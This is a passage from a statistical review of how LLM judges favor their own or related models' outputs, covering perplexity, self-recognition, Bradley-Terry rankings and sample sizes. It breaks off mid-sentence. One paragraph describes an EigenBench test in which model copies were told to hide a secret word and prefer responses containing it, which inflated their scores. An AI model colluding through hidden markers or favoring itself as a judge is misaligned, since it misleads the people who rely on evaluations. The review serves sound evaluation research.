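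Style accounts for part of the effect. When another model rewrote the students' answers to remove stylistic habits, the GPT–Gemini score fell from 17.5 to 9.0 percent. Removing formatting lowered it nearly as much. The Llama–Gemini score fell less, from 18.8 to about 14.5 percent with either change.

### Familiar text

One proposed cause would cover favoritism toward oneself, one's siblings and one's students alike. A judge may prefer text that it finds predictable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens (words or parts of words), with $p_t$ the probability the model gave to token $t$ after reading the ones before it,

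$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

A model has a perplexity of 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token a probability of one tenth. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, and text by related models probably does too.

In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared the choices of LLM judges with people's votes between pairs of answers. Most of the judges chose the answer with lower perplexity (the one more predictable to the judge) more readily than people did. At a given difference in perplexity, most judges chose their own answers about as often as other models'. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference may be a preference for familiar text.

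The data can't establish that judges prefer a text because it is predictable to them, since nobody changed a text's perplexity while keeping the rest of it fixed, and a predictable answer may also be clearer or more conventional. The researchers also couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight judges. GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5 percent of the time when they chose its answer and 42.5 percent when they didn't. That gap may partly reflect careless votes, since voters chose GPT-4's answers in 1,960 of 2,238 cases and its few losses probably include a larger share of mistakes.

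Later results suggest that familiarity is at most part of the explanation. Pombal and colleagues found that, among texts in the lowest quarter of perplexity, judges still wrongly passed their own programs 1.48 times as often as unrelated ones, though on medical questions the ratio was only 1.03. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), which studied judges' bias toward English, found a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between preference and the difference in log perplexity. The bias remained when the difference in perplexity was held fixed.

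### Recognizing one's own text

In 2024, Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng proposed another cause: models favor their own text partly because they can recognize it. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested this by changing the text. Their judges answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. The main analysis covers cases where the judge's answer was wrong and the other model's was right.

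In these cases, judges that picked an answer as their own also tended to prefer it, with a correlation of 0.63. Pombal and colleagues found something similar with programs, where the self ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for the rest. Neither result shows that recognition comes before preference, because a judge with no memory of writing either answer may pick whichever one it agrees with as its own.

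Mahbub and Feng had an outside model replace two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms, and self-preference fell. The swaps changed a judge's choices much less when two other models had written the answers. People who compared 500 pairs of original and altered answers saw no difference in quality. Small details of wording therefore cause some self-preference.

Whether they work through recognition is less clear. The table shows four additional judges:

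| Judge | Recognized its own answer, before → after | Chose the correct rival answer, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 26.8% → 33.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 28.8% → 32.2% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 28.3% → 31.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 60.6% → 63.9% |

Mistral Small almost never recognized its own answers, yet it preferred them in 73 percent of the cases where they were wrong. It also improved the most after the swaps, although its recognition barely changed. Familiarity could explain this better than recognition, because replacing two of the judge's own words makes the answer less predictable to that judge. The experiment changed recognition and familiarity together, so it can't separate their effects.

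In the second, more extensive rewording, the judge paraphrased the rival's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. Both recognition and self-preference rose, whereas self-preference should have almost vanished if style were its only cause. Mahbub and Feng conclude that judges rely on which answer they believe when the styles no longer differ. Paraphrasing could also have contributed by weakening the rival's argument, since a judge may be less convincing when it restates a view it rejects.

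A third test separated the effects of style and belief by pairing the judge's chosen option with the rival's explanation, and the rival's option with the judge's explanation. The three larger judges became more likely to accept the correct option when it came with their own explanation, while the two smaller ones became more likely to keep their wrong option, so no single cause explains the results for all five judges.

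The student models give another reason to doubt that a judge must recognize an answer's source to favor it. Li and colleagues asked the teachers to identify their own students' answers, and none did much better than guessing. A small classifier could tell the three students apart 82 percent of the time, so their answers did differ in detectable ways, and the judges responded to those differences without being able to identify the source.

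### Reciprocity between strangers

An AI judge that reads unsigned text can't favor another model in return for being favored, so dyadic reciprocity (the correlation between a pair's two relationship effects) has a narrower meaning than it does among people. It measures how much of the relationship variance comes from causes that act in both directions.

Shared lineage is a symmetric cause of favoritism, because if one model is another's sibling, the reverse is also true. The similarity measure of Goel and colleagues is also symmetric. A preference for some feature of another model's writing need not be mutual. For example, Luna's preference for Anthropic's models doesn't imply that Claude prefers Luna.

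Suppose siblings give each other a bonus of $\lambda$, a share $p$ of all pairs are siblings, and everything else in the relationship effects, including error, is independent with variance $\sigma^2$. Dyadic reciprocity is then roughly

$$\frac{\lambda^2 p(1-p)}{\lambda^2 p(1-p) + \sigma^2}$$

In a grid of eight models, two from each of four developers, 4 of the 28 pairs are siblings. With a sibling bonus of half a point and $\sigma$ also half a point, the correlation is only 0.11. A low correlation is therefore weak evidence against family favoritism, which the family term tests much more directly.

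Squaring $\lambda$ removes its sign, so models from the same family that underrate each other also produce positive reciprocity. In the grid of spacecraft plans, dyadic reciprocity is 0.74, largely because the two OpenAI models underrated each other and so did the two Google models. Adding a family term to the equation lowers the correlation to about 0.27. Four models are far too few to trust either figure, but the same comparison in a larger grid would show how much of the reciprocity is due to a shared developer.

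Lineage can also affect generalized reciprocity, the correlation between how leniently a model rates others and how highly they rate it. In the example with three siblings and two outsiders, the siblings' bonuses for one another raise both the scores they give and the scores they receive. The siblings' perceiver and target effects are all +0.27 and the outsiders' are all −0.40, so the correlation is 1, even though none of the five models is more lenient in general or better than the others.

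## Tournaments in which judges choose or rank instead of scoring

Many evaluations use pairwise judging, in which the judge sees two outputs and picks the better one instead of scoring them. As with rankings, the judge cannot be lenient to every output, which removes one of the three explanations for a high score. But pairwise judging also changes how favoritism appears in the results.

### The Bradley-Terry model

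The usual way to turn pairwise choices into a ranking is a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each contestant $j$ a single number, its strength $\theta_j$, and the chance of winning depends only on the difference between two strengths:

$$P(j \text{ beats } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_j - \theta_k)}}$$

Suppose model A wins 73 of 100 comparisons with model B. The natural logarithm of the odds, 73/27, is 0.99, so A's strength is about one unit above B's. If B is also one unit above model C, A should beat C about 88 percent of the time, even if A and C have never been compared. Adding the same amount to every strength doesn't change the predicted win rates, so researchers fix the zero point, for example by making the strengths add up to zero. Elo ratings express the same strengths on a scale where one unit is about 174 points.

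To see what happens to harshness, imagine that judge $i$ privately scores both outputs in the way the social relations model describes and picks the higher one. Leaving out error, its choice depends on

$$(m + a_i + b_j + r_{ij}) - (m + a_i + b_k + r_{ik}) = (b_j - b_k) + (r_{ij} - r_{ik})$$

The perceiver effect $a_i$ cancels, so a harsh judge and a lenient one that otherwise agree will make the same choices. The overall level cancels too, so the choices don't show whether either output is any good.

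### A fixed amount of support

A judge's support for a model is the share of that model's comparisons that the judge awards to it. Four models form six pairs, and the judge gives one win per pair, or half a win to each side for a tie. Each model appears in three pairs, so the judge's support for the four models always adds up to 200 percent and averages 50 percent.

Every row of the grid has the same total, so perceiver variance is zero and generalized reciprocity can't be calculated. Support is also zero-sum. If a judge raises its own model's win rate by six points, the other three models lose an average of two points each. With scores, a judge can give itself an extra point without lowering the others' scores.

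### Four families judging each other

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how this zero-sum arithmetic can mislead researchers who look for family effects. The study used a larger and a smaller model from each of four open model families, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. No judge rated its own text, so any favoritism was toward the other model in its family.

For each of 194 prompts, a judge from each of the four families compared all six pairs of answers in both orders, for a total of 194 × 6 × 2 × 4 = 9,312 judgments. If a judge picked the same answer both times, that answer won. If its choice changed with the order, each answer got half a win.

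Let $P_{jc}$ be the support that judge family $j$ gives to answers by family $c$. Because there are no perceiver effects,

$$P_{jc} = 0.5 + b_c + \gamma_{jc}$$

Here $b_c$ is the general standing of family $c$, and $\gamma_{jc}$ is the particular support it gets from judge $j$. The $b_c$ sum to zero, and the $\gamma_{jc}$ sum to zero in each row and each column.

The obvious test of whether family $f$ favors itself is to compare its judge's support for its own family with the same judge's support for the others. The other three standings add up to $-b_f$, and the other three values of $\gamma$ in the row add up to $-\gamma_{ff}$. The judge's average support for the others is therefore $0.5 - (b_f + \gamma_{ff})/3$, and

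$$P_{ff} - \text{average of the rest of the row} = \tfrac{4}{3}(b_f + \gamma_{ff})$$

The result includes $b_f$, so a family that writes good answers will seem to favor itself. The better test is to hold the author constant and compare judges. The rest of the column averages $0.5 + b_f - \gamma_{ff}/3$, so

$$P_{ff} - \text{average of the rest of the column} = \tfrac{4}{3}\gamma_{ff}$$

These are the social-comparison and self-insight measures again, applied to families. The self-insight measure normally mixes in leniency, but here there is none. In percentage points, with small differences due to rounding, the results are:

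| Family | Support from its own judge | Its judge's support for others | Other judges' support for it | Row comparison | Column comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | 54.4 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | 50.9 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | 45.9 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | 42.1 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

Qwen looks strongly biased and Yi perfectly fair in the row comparison, but both get the same 7.6-point lift from their own judge in the column comparison. The average lift is 6.7 points, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 8.4. Qwen wrote the strongest answers and Yi the weakest, and the row comparison correlates with Bradley-Terry strength at 0.95 across the four families. The column comparison correlates with strength at −0.24, which is no evidence of a link with so few families.

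Awuni and colleagues also controlled for quality in a regression, using 248 pairs on which two human annotators agreed. The family coefficient went from 0.370 to 0.382 in log-odds, and they take this as evidence that quality doesn't explain the effect. But the balanced design made it nearly certain that the coefficient would barely change. All four judges saw every pair, so whichever answer the humans preferred, one judge was related to its author and another to the other answer's author. The human labels therefore couldn't account for the effect. The regression also doesn't show whether the related judge or the other three judged an answer more accurately.

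The researchers also controlled for how predictable the judge found the first 400 characters of each answer. The figures imply a perplexity of about 2 for answers from the judge's own family and about 4 for the rest. Adding this control to the regression reduced the family coefficient by 61 percent, from 0.299 to 0.116. The researchers describe the drop as an association, not as the share of the family effect that predictability causes.

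### Judges that follow the order

In 55.4 percent of comparisons, the judge's choice changed when the two answers swapped places. Random error can't easily explain a rate that high, because a judge that independently picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time would change its choice with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never more than one half.

A judge that ignores the content and picks the first answer with probability $q$ changes its choice whenever it picks the same position twice, which has probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. Gemma's rate was 78.8 percent, which such a judge would produce by picking the first answer about 88 percent of the time. The rates for Yi, Llama and Qwen were 53.4, 47.3 and 42.1 percent. The last two are low enough that random error could explain them, but so could a mild preference for one position.

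Testing both orders keeps this habit from favoring any family, but counting a changed choice as half a win for each side also erases any real preference the judge had. In comparisons where the judge made the same choice in both orders, the average family lift was 21.1 points, compared with 6.7 overall. Keeping only these comparisons changes the mix of judges and pairs, and Qwen contributes many more of them than Gemma, so the higher figure is not a better estimate. Across 72 other ways of running the analysis, the lift ranged from 3.9 to 23.1 points. A positive lift is therefore well supported for these four families, but its size depends heavily on the method.

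Awuni and colleagues note that 6.7 points is more than most gaps between neighbors on the AlpacaEval leaderboard, where the median gap in the top ten was 1.09 points. In a panel of four judges, a single related judge would raise a family's average by only a quarter of 6.7, or 1.7 points, which could still change the order of models with close scores.

### Displacement in rankings

Rankings are zero-sum in the same way, which affects the medical study's finding that eight judges ranked their own answers an average of 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Ansari and colleagues do not correct for this, but the calculation is short.

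Suppose each judge ranks its own answer $d$ places higher than it would if another model had written it. The other seven answers lose $d$ places between them, or $d/7$ each on average. Each answer is then $d$ places too high in its author's ranking and, on average, $d/7$ places too low in everyone else's. The measured gap is

$$d + \frac{d}{7} = \frac{8}{7}d$$

A gap of 1.22 places therefore implies a lift of 1.22 × 7/8, or about 1.07 places. The remaining 0.15 comes from the other judges lifting their own answers. With $n$ judges, the gap is $n/(n-1)$ times the lift, so the correction matters most in small tournaments. In the four-family study the factor is 4/3, and the 6.7-point gap consists of about 5.0 points of extra support from a family's own judge and 1.7 points lost to the other judges' favoritism. This matches the published averages, in which judges gave their own families 55.1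 percent support, 5.1 points above an even share.

The loss of $d/7$ is an average, and answers near the top may lose more, because an answer drops only if the judge's own answer passes it. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked its own medical answers at about 1.7 on average, while the other judges ranked them at 4.7. A jump like that mostly pushes down the answers in second, third and fourth place and doesn't affect the weakest.

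If all eight judges move their own answers up by $d$ places and the losses spread evenly over the other seven, the final ranking doesn't change, because each answer gains $d$ places once and loses $d/7$ places seven times. Unequal lifts can change it. If only one judge favors itself, by three places, its answer gains about 0.43 places on a typical rival, averaged over all eight rankings. Leaving out each judge's ranking of its own answer reduces this advantage to about 0.06 places but doesn't remove it, because the rivals are still too low in the favoring judge's list. Deleting each judge's own answer from its list and renumbering the remaining seven removes the advantage completely.

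### A council of twenty models

In the Language Model Council of Zhao and colleagues, 20 models wrote the test, took it and judged the results. Each model expanded five short scenarios about emotional conflicts into detailed dilemmas, and all 20 then responded to all 100 dilemmas. Every model compared each response with one from the same reference model, Qwen-1.5-32B, and saw each pair in both orders. Judges could call one response slightly better or much better, and "much better" counted as three wins.

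Two of the study's measures correspond to parts of the grid:

- **Affinity** is the score a model gets when only one judge's votes count. It is the raw content of a single cell.
- **Self-enhancement bias** is a model's affinity for itself minus its score from the whole council. This is close to the self-insight measure, except that the council's score includes the model's own vote.

With a single reference model, row totals are no longer constant, and something like leniency returns. A judge that dislikes Qwen-1.5-32B's responses will give high win rates to all the other models, including itself. Its self-enhancement bias will then be positive even if it doesn't particularly favor its own responses.

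Twelve of the 20 models had a positive bias. If each were equally likely to be positive or negative, 12 or more would be positive about a quarter of the time, so this is little evidence of a general tendency. The ranking was similar when Zhao and colleagues left out the self-judged comparisons, and they conclude that the council neutralizes the bias. Much of the effect is dilution, since an undeserved 20 points from one judge in 20 adds only one point overall, less than the typical margin of error.

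The council's ranking therefore estimates target effects. It averages over the judges' views of the reference model, their relationship effects and their self terms, but it keeps any preference that most judges share. Qwen-1.5-110B ranked first, ahead of GPT-4o, which led the human-voted Chatbot Arena at the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the choice of reference model may have helped Qwen-1.5-110B, because its opponent was always a smaller, weaker version of itself.

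### Giving discerning judges more weight

An ordinary Bradley-Terry model treats all judges' votes alike, even if some judges choose almost at random. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, add one number per judge:

$$P(\text{judge } i \text{ prefers } j \text{ to } k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g_i(\theta_j - \theta_k)}}$$

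The discrimination $g_i$ is how strongly judge $i$ responds to differences in strength between contestants. It plays the same role as sensitivity in the extended social relations model. In a pool of eight judges, the highest value was 3.51, for Kimi K2 Thinking Turbo, and the lowest was 0.046, for a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output. If one contestant is half a unit stronger than another, the first judge should pick it 85 percent of the time and the second only 51 percent. The first judge's votes therefore provide a lot of information about the contestants' strengths, while the second's provide almost none.

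Doubling every $g_i$ and halving every strength gives the same probabilities, so the scale is arbitrary. Xu and colleagues fix the scale by making the logarithms of the discriminations add up to zero. They prove that the estimates approach the true values as comparisons accumulate, provided the equation is correct. In their simulations, an ordinary Bradley-Terry model that ignored the differences between judges gave wrong strengths, and its estimated uncertainty shrank as the data grew.

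They also applied the method to real judges, including a panel of 20 on UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers. On data from Chatbot Arena, with ten judges, weighting raised the rank correlation with human votes from 0.970 to 0.996. It also moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which the researchers treat as a correction. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with margins of error of about 0.21, so the gap was too small to distinguish the two.

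The weighted intervals were about 5 percent narrower than the unweighted ones, which Xu and colleagues count as a gain in precision. But the two sets of strengths are on different scales. The weighted strengths span 1.31 units from the first-ranked model to the last, and the unweighted ones span 1.93, so the weighted intervals are wider relative to the differences between models.

This method estimates target effects and differences in sensitivity. It has no term for a judge's preference for a particular model or for itself, so it treats both as random error. It also assumes that judges' errors are independent once their discriminations are known. As a result, it can reward a shared bias and penalize a judge that is right when the others are wrong, as can the consensus correction in *UDA*. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model shared biases and caution that discrimination does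 not measure correctness.

### Trust that depends on trust

*EigenBench* weights judges by how highly the group rates their own work. Each judge compares pairs of responses against a written set of values, without knowing who wrote them. The researchers then fit a version of the Bradley-Terry model in which the strength of model $j$ in the eyes of judge $i$ is a product of two short lists of numbers:

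$$\theta_{ij} = u_{i1}v_{j1} + u_{i2}v_{j2} + \dots + u_{id}v_{jd}$$

The numbers $v_j$ describe the model's behavior on $d$ hidden qualities, and $u_i$ describes how much weight the judge gives each. With $d = 1$, all judges respond to the same quality and differ mainly in how strongly, much as in the framework of Xu and colleagues. With as many qualities as judges, each judge can have its own ranking, and this choice of $d$ often fitted best. The method therefore estimates relationship effects instead of treating them as error. In one test, Claude 3.5 Haiku judged kindness while playing 20 historical figures, and the judges' lists lined up from secular figures, such as Lenin and Richard Feynman, to religious ones, such as Pope Francis.

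From these strengths the researchers calculate a trust matrix. Its entry $T_{ij}$ is roughly the probability that judge $i$ would pick model $j$'s response as the best of all, so each row adds up to 1. The final scores $t_j$ satisfy

$$t_j = \sum_i t_i T_{ij}$$

Each judge's opinion counts in proportion to its own score. Suppose judge A gives itself 80 percent of its trust and B 20 percent, while B gives A 40 percent and itself 60 percent. With equal weights, A would score 60 percent. With trust weighting, A's score $t_A$ must satisfy $t_A = 0.8t_A + 0.4(1 - t_A)$, which gives 67 percent.

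The matrix includes each model's trust in itself, so trust weighting can amplify self-favoritism. If A raised its trust in itself to 90 percent, its score would rise by 5 points with equal weights but by 13 with trust weighting. The amplification nearly disappears in larger, more even groups. Among eight equally trusted models, one that gave itself 5 extra points would gain 0.66 points with trust weighting, compared with 0.63 with equal weights.

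The researchers tested the method on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with known answers. Fifteen models judged which of two chosen answers was right, and the resulting ranking had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the true ranking. This is good evidence that the models can rank each other on such questions, but it provides little evidence about trust weighting, because the final scores ranged only from 0.048 to 0.076. The most trusted judge therefore counted for 1.6 times as much as the least trusted.

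In another test, the researchers deliberately created a family effect. They told copies of GPT-4.1 Mini to include a secret word in their responses and to prefer any response that contained it. As they added more of these copies to a group of three ordinary models, the copies' scores rose rapidly, while the ordinary models' scores relative to each other hardly changed. The trust scores counted the copies' favoritism toward each other as quality. *EigenBench* can describe such relationships through its judges' lists, but its final score includes both these relationships and the self cells.

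### Preferences that go in circles

All these models work only if judges are reasonably consistent. A judge that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has nontransitive preferences, and no set of strengths can reproduce them. Such a cycle can't arise if each output has a single fixed score.

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* reports how often a judge's choices form a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) on instructions from AlpacaEval. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0 percent of instructions produced a circle when the three contestants differed clearly in ability, and 8.5 percent when they were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21 to 23 percent however close the contestants were, not far from the 25 percent expected of a judge that tossed a coin for every pair.

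Following the order was one cause, and more than 96 percent of GPT-3.5-Turbo's triples included at least one choice that depended on the order. But GPT-4-Turbo also produced some circles from choices that did not change with the order. It may have used different criteria for different pairs, such as accuracy for one and clarity for another.

Circles on single instructions mostly disappear in averages. Among 20 models, the researchers found no full circle in overall win rates when they showed each pair of answers in both orders, but smaller inconsistencies remained. As a judge, GPT-4-Turbo split its votes evenly between its own answers and GPT-4o's, and preferred GPT-4o's answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68 percent of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry model, it should also have preferred its own answers to Claude 3 Opus's 68 percent of the time, but it did so 72 percent of the time.

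Such gaps matter when every contestant meets only one baseline model, as in AlpacaEval and the Language Model Council. When the researchers used each of the 20 models as the baseline in turn, only 20 percent of models kept the same rank. They propose having every model meet every other and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the results. With answer length controlled, this raised the Kendall rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.821 to 0.863, a modest gain equivalent to putting four more of the 190 pairs of models in the same order as Chatbot Arena.

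Adding a checklist to the judge's instructions slightly reduced the number of circles, while asking for step-by-step reasoning and allowing ties increased it. *ELSPR* (2025) calls the improvement from such prompt changes limited and focuses instead on inconsistent preferences in judges' training data. Having judges first write a separate assessment of each response may help more. In *EigenBench*, judges produced circles 3 to 6 percent of the time with that step and 5 to 15 percent without it.

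### When a new judge changes the ranking

Leniency can't affect pairwise choices, so a ranking that changes with the judge must reflect relationship effects or error. Han and Kim measured how much rankings change in their study of 4,000 Chatbot Arena comparisons. They shared the common expectation that judges disagree with people on many single comparisons but still rank the contestants similarly. They preregistered a prediction that the median rank correlation with the voters would exceed 0.8, but it was 0.67.

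With nine contestants there are 36 pairs to put in order, and a random ranking would get about 18 of them wrong:

| Judge | Rank correlation with voters | Pairs in a different order from the voters' | Same verdict in both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 2 | 83.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 2 | 85.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 89.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 6 | 87.6% |
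| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 15 | 78.5% |

These judges were much less sensitive to the order of the answers than those in the four-family study, but the more consistent judges did not necessarily agree more with the voters. Opus, the most consistent of the five, ordered six pairs differently from the voters. A majority vote of all five judges got four pairs wrong, more than either of the two best judges did alone.

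A researcher without human votes might check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another company. Han and Kim tested this on the 23 pairings in which the voters had a clear preference. Single inexpensive judges agreed with the voters 80 percent of the time on average. When two of these judges reached the same conclusion, it matched the voters' 90 percent of the time.

The whole gain came from filtering out the mistakes of Luna, which was wrong in half of its clear conclusions. When Haiku had to agree with Luna, seven of eight conclusions were right, but the other 15 pairings had no conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite gained nothing from confirming each other, because they shared their only mistake. A researcher without human votes couldn't tell which of these situations applied.

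Collecting more verdicts from the same judge often didn't help either. Even in the largest samples, which had up to 100 verdicts per pairing, Opus failed to reproduce the voters' preference reliably in eight of the 23 pairings, and Luna failed in 16.

One limit of the study is that Han and Kim dropped a planned sixth judge after seeing some of the results, though they give a practical reason. Another is that it had only nine contestants. Every judge's rank correlation was within the range that randomly placed disagreements could produce, so the correlations alone can't separate relationship effects from error. The results for particular developers show that some of the disagreement was systematic. For example, the voters ranked Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine contestants, while Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same developer, both ranked it fourth.

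## How many models, prompts and repeats a grid needs

More data can separate relationship effects from random error, but it has to be the right kind. A researcher can add models, add questions, reword the judges' instructions, ask the authors for new answers or ask the judges again, and each of these reduces a different uncertainty. (A "prompt" can be either the question an author answers or the instruction a judge follows. The two play different roles in a grid.)

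### What each kind of repeat separates

Suppose every author answers the same $Q$ questions $T$ times each, and every judge scores each answer $R$ times. For question $q$, answer $t$ and run $u$, the score is

$$y_{ijqtu} = m + a_i + b_j + r_{ij} + d_q + a_{iq} + b_{jq} + r_{ijq} + b_{jqt} + r_{ijqt} + e_{ijqtu}$$

The terms up to $r_{ij}$ come from the basic social relations model, and $d_q$ is how easy the question is. Terms with extra subscripts are the same effects for a single question or answer. A judge may be harsher than usual on question $q$ ($a_{iq}$), an author may be better than usual on it ($b_{jq}$), and the judge may score that author's answers to it higher than the other effects predict ($r_{ijq}$). The error $e_{ijqtu}$ is the part of the score that changes when the judge scores the same answer again.

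Averaging a cell and subtracting leniency and quality leaves the stable pair effect $r_{ij}$ plus noise with variance

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{rq}}{Q} + \frac{\sigma^2_{rt}}{QT} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{QTR}$$

where $\sigma^2_{rq}$ and $\sigma^2_{rt}$ are the variances of the judge's particular reactions to an author on one question and in one answer. New questions reduce all of this noise. New answers to old questions leave the part tied to the question, and re-asking reduces only the run-to-run part. For a fixed number of judgments, the best choice is therefore as many questions as possible, with one answer and one run each.

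| What the researcher repeats | What this measures | What stays mixed together |
|---|---|---|
| Same judge, same answer | Run-to-run noise | The judge's reactions to the author, the question and the answer |
| New answer to the same question | How much depends on the particular answer | The judge's reactions to the author in general and on this question |
| New question | Whether the pair effect holds across questions | Noise from the question, the answer and the run, unless some of these are repeated too |
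| Reworded instruction | Whether the pair effect survives rewording | The judge's reactions to the author, the question and the answer |

In *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026), nine judges scored answers by 42 systems (14 models in three configurations each) from 0 to 5, three times per answer. For MT-Bench questions, the published results imply a variance of about 0.03 for a judge's stable reaction to a system, 0.27 for its reaction to that system's answer to one question, and 0.12 for run-to-run noise. If each judge scored one answer from each system once, only about 7 percent of the variance left after removing leniency and quality would be stable. Scoring the same answer 50 times would raise this to 10 percent, while scoring answers to 50 different questions would raise it to 79 percent.

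Asking new questions also measures a contestant's average score more precisely than collecting more answers to the same questions. Based on the variances that Zhu and colleagues report for GPT-5.2, an average over eight questions asked ten times each would have 5.5 times the variance of an average over 80 questions asked once each. The advantage is smaller when comparing contestants that answer the same questions, because the effects of question difficulty that they share cancel out.

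Repeating the same prompt mostly measures the effect of temperature, which the researcher sets. In *Rating Roulette* (2025), the most consistent judge on MT-Bench, Qwen 3, gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3 percent of items. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, the scores for 20 responses did not change at all between repeats. Temperature can account for much of such a difference. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) cites earlier studies in which judges repeated their verdicts more than 95 percent of the time at temperature 0 but as little as 70 percent at temperature 1. Sunkavalli attributes 38 to 100 percent of the variation between repeated gradings to temperature, depending on the judge.

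Near-perfect agreement between repeats can also be a software artifact. In Anand's first data, 99.8 percent of repeated judgments were identical because the service that relayed the requests had stored the first response and returned it again. The problem was visible in the logs because they included an identifier for each response.

Even a judge that is perfectly consistent for any one wording can give different scores when the instruction is reworded, and repeating the same wording won't reveal this. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) illustrates this with simulated data. Repeated runs of one model with one wording agreed closely, with Krippendorff's alpha between 0.91 and 0.94. But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 when other models and wordings counted as equally acceptable. Averaging five runs raised it to 0.78, while averaging one run from each of three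 models raised it to 0.87. The rewordings must keep the same criteria, since adding a criterion changes what the judge measures.

### Three grids with 21,828 choices

Żatuchin's re-analysis of a study by Laurito and colleagues shows how much a small grid can establish about self-favoritism. The study measured models' preference for model-written text. Its final version used five models as both writers and judges, producing three five-by-five grids, one each for products, paper abstracts and films. Each cell is the share of trials in which a judge chose a particular model's text over a human's. Żatuchin rebuilt all 75 cells from public records of 21,828 valid trials, and every cell matched the published value.

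Żatuchin then fitted

$$y_{ij} = m + a_i + b_j + \gamma S_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

where $S_{ij}$ again marks the self cells and $e_{ij}$ includes the relationship effect. As in any complete grid, the own-model term $\gamma$ is the average of the self cells minus the average of the other cells.

Żatuchin used an exact permutation test to check whether $\gamma$ could have arisen by chance. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 ways to pick five cells with one from each row and column, and the diagonal is one of them. If models rated their own text no differently from other models' text, the diagonal would be no more likely than any other set to have a high average. The *p*-value is therefore the share of the 120 sets, including the diagonal itself, whose average is at least as high as the diagonal's. The test doesn't assume a particular shape for the noise, but it can't give a *p*-value below 1/120, or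 about 0.008.

| Grid | Self cells | Other cells | Own-model term | Sets that did at least as well | *p* | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | 0.788 | 0.775 | +0.013 | 29 of 120 | 0.24 | −0.026 to 0.053 |
| Paper abstracts | 0.605 | 0.615 | −0.010 | 89 of 120 | 0.74 | −0.046 to 0.027 |
| Films | 0.674 | 0.620 | +0.054 | 8 of 120 | 0.07 | −0.013 to 0.121 |
| All three | – | – | +0.019 | 17 of 120 | 0.14 | −0.008 to 0.046 |

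The pooled estimate is less than two percentage points and could easily be due to chance. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the average effect across the three grids is 4.2 points, and an average effect of five points would have had a 97 percent chance of being detected. However, the interval for films alone still includes an effect of 12 points.

The order of the two texts greatly distorted some cells. Llama 3.1 70B chose its own product descriptions about 20 points less often than other models' descriptions. But it followed the order in 72 percent of the comparisons involving its own text and only 26 percent of the others. Where it chose the same text in both orders, it favored its own by about two points. In the four rows of the grids that Żatuchin could check, removing the choices that followed the order left the average self-favoritism almost unchanged.

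(Żatuchin discloses running a company that sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands. The counts behind the re-analysis are public.)

### Why counting trials overstates certainty

A regression on the same data, with individual trials as the unit of analysis, appears to show strong self-favoritism. The pooled own-model coefficient is 0.135 in log-odds, with a standard error of 0.034 and a *z* of 3.9, which would normally be very strong evidence.

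All the trials in a cell share the same judge and author. If GPT-3.5 happens to rate Mixtral's style low, hundreds of trials will confirm that without adding evidence about self-favoritism. Across the three grids, the variance between cells is about four times what random sampling of trials would produce. Allowing for this doubles the standard error and cuts *z* to about 2.

A *z* of 2 is still stronger evidence than a *p*-value of 0.14. Much of the remaining gap probably comes from weighting. Films dominate the regression because they supplied more than half the trials and had by far the largest own-model term, whereas the exact test weights each grid equally.

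Leaderboards can have the same problem. Anand found that resampling only the questions makes the margins of error for the difference between two systems 1.3 to 2.8 times too small, because it leaves out the uncertainty from the choice of judge.

### More models or more trials

The standard error of the own-model term in a single grid is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + p(1-p)/n}{k-1}}$$

$k$ is the number of models, $n$ is the number of trials per cell, and $p$ (not the *p*-value) is the typical share of trials in which a judge chooses the model-written text. The standard deviation $s$ measures the differences between cells that remain however many trials each cell has, which are mostly relationship effects. The divisor $k-1$ comes from comparing $k$ self cells with $k(k-1)$ others, since $1/k + 1/[k(k-1)] = 1/(k-1)$.

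With Żatuchin's values of $s = 0.037$ and $p = 0.7$, the chance of detecting a true effect of five points is:

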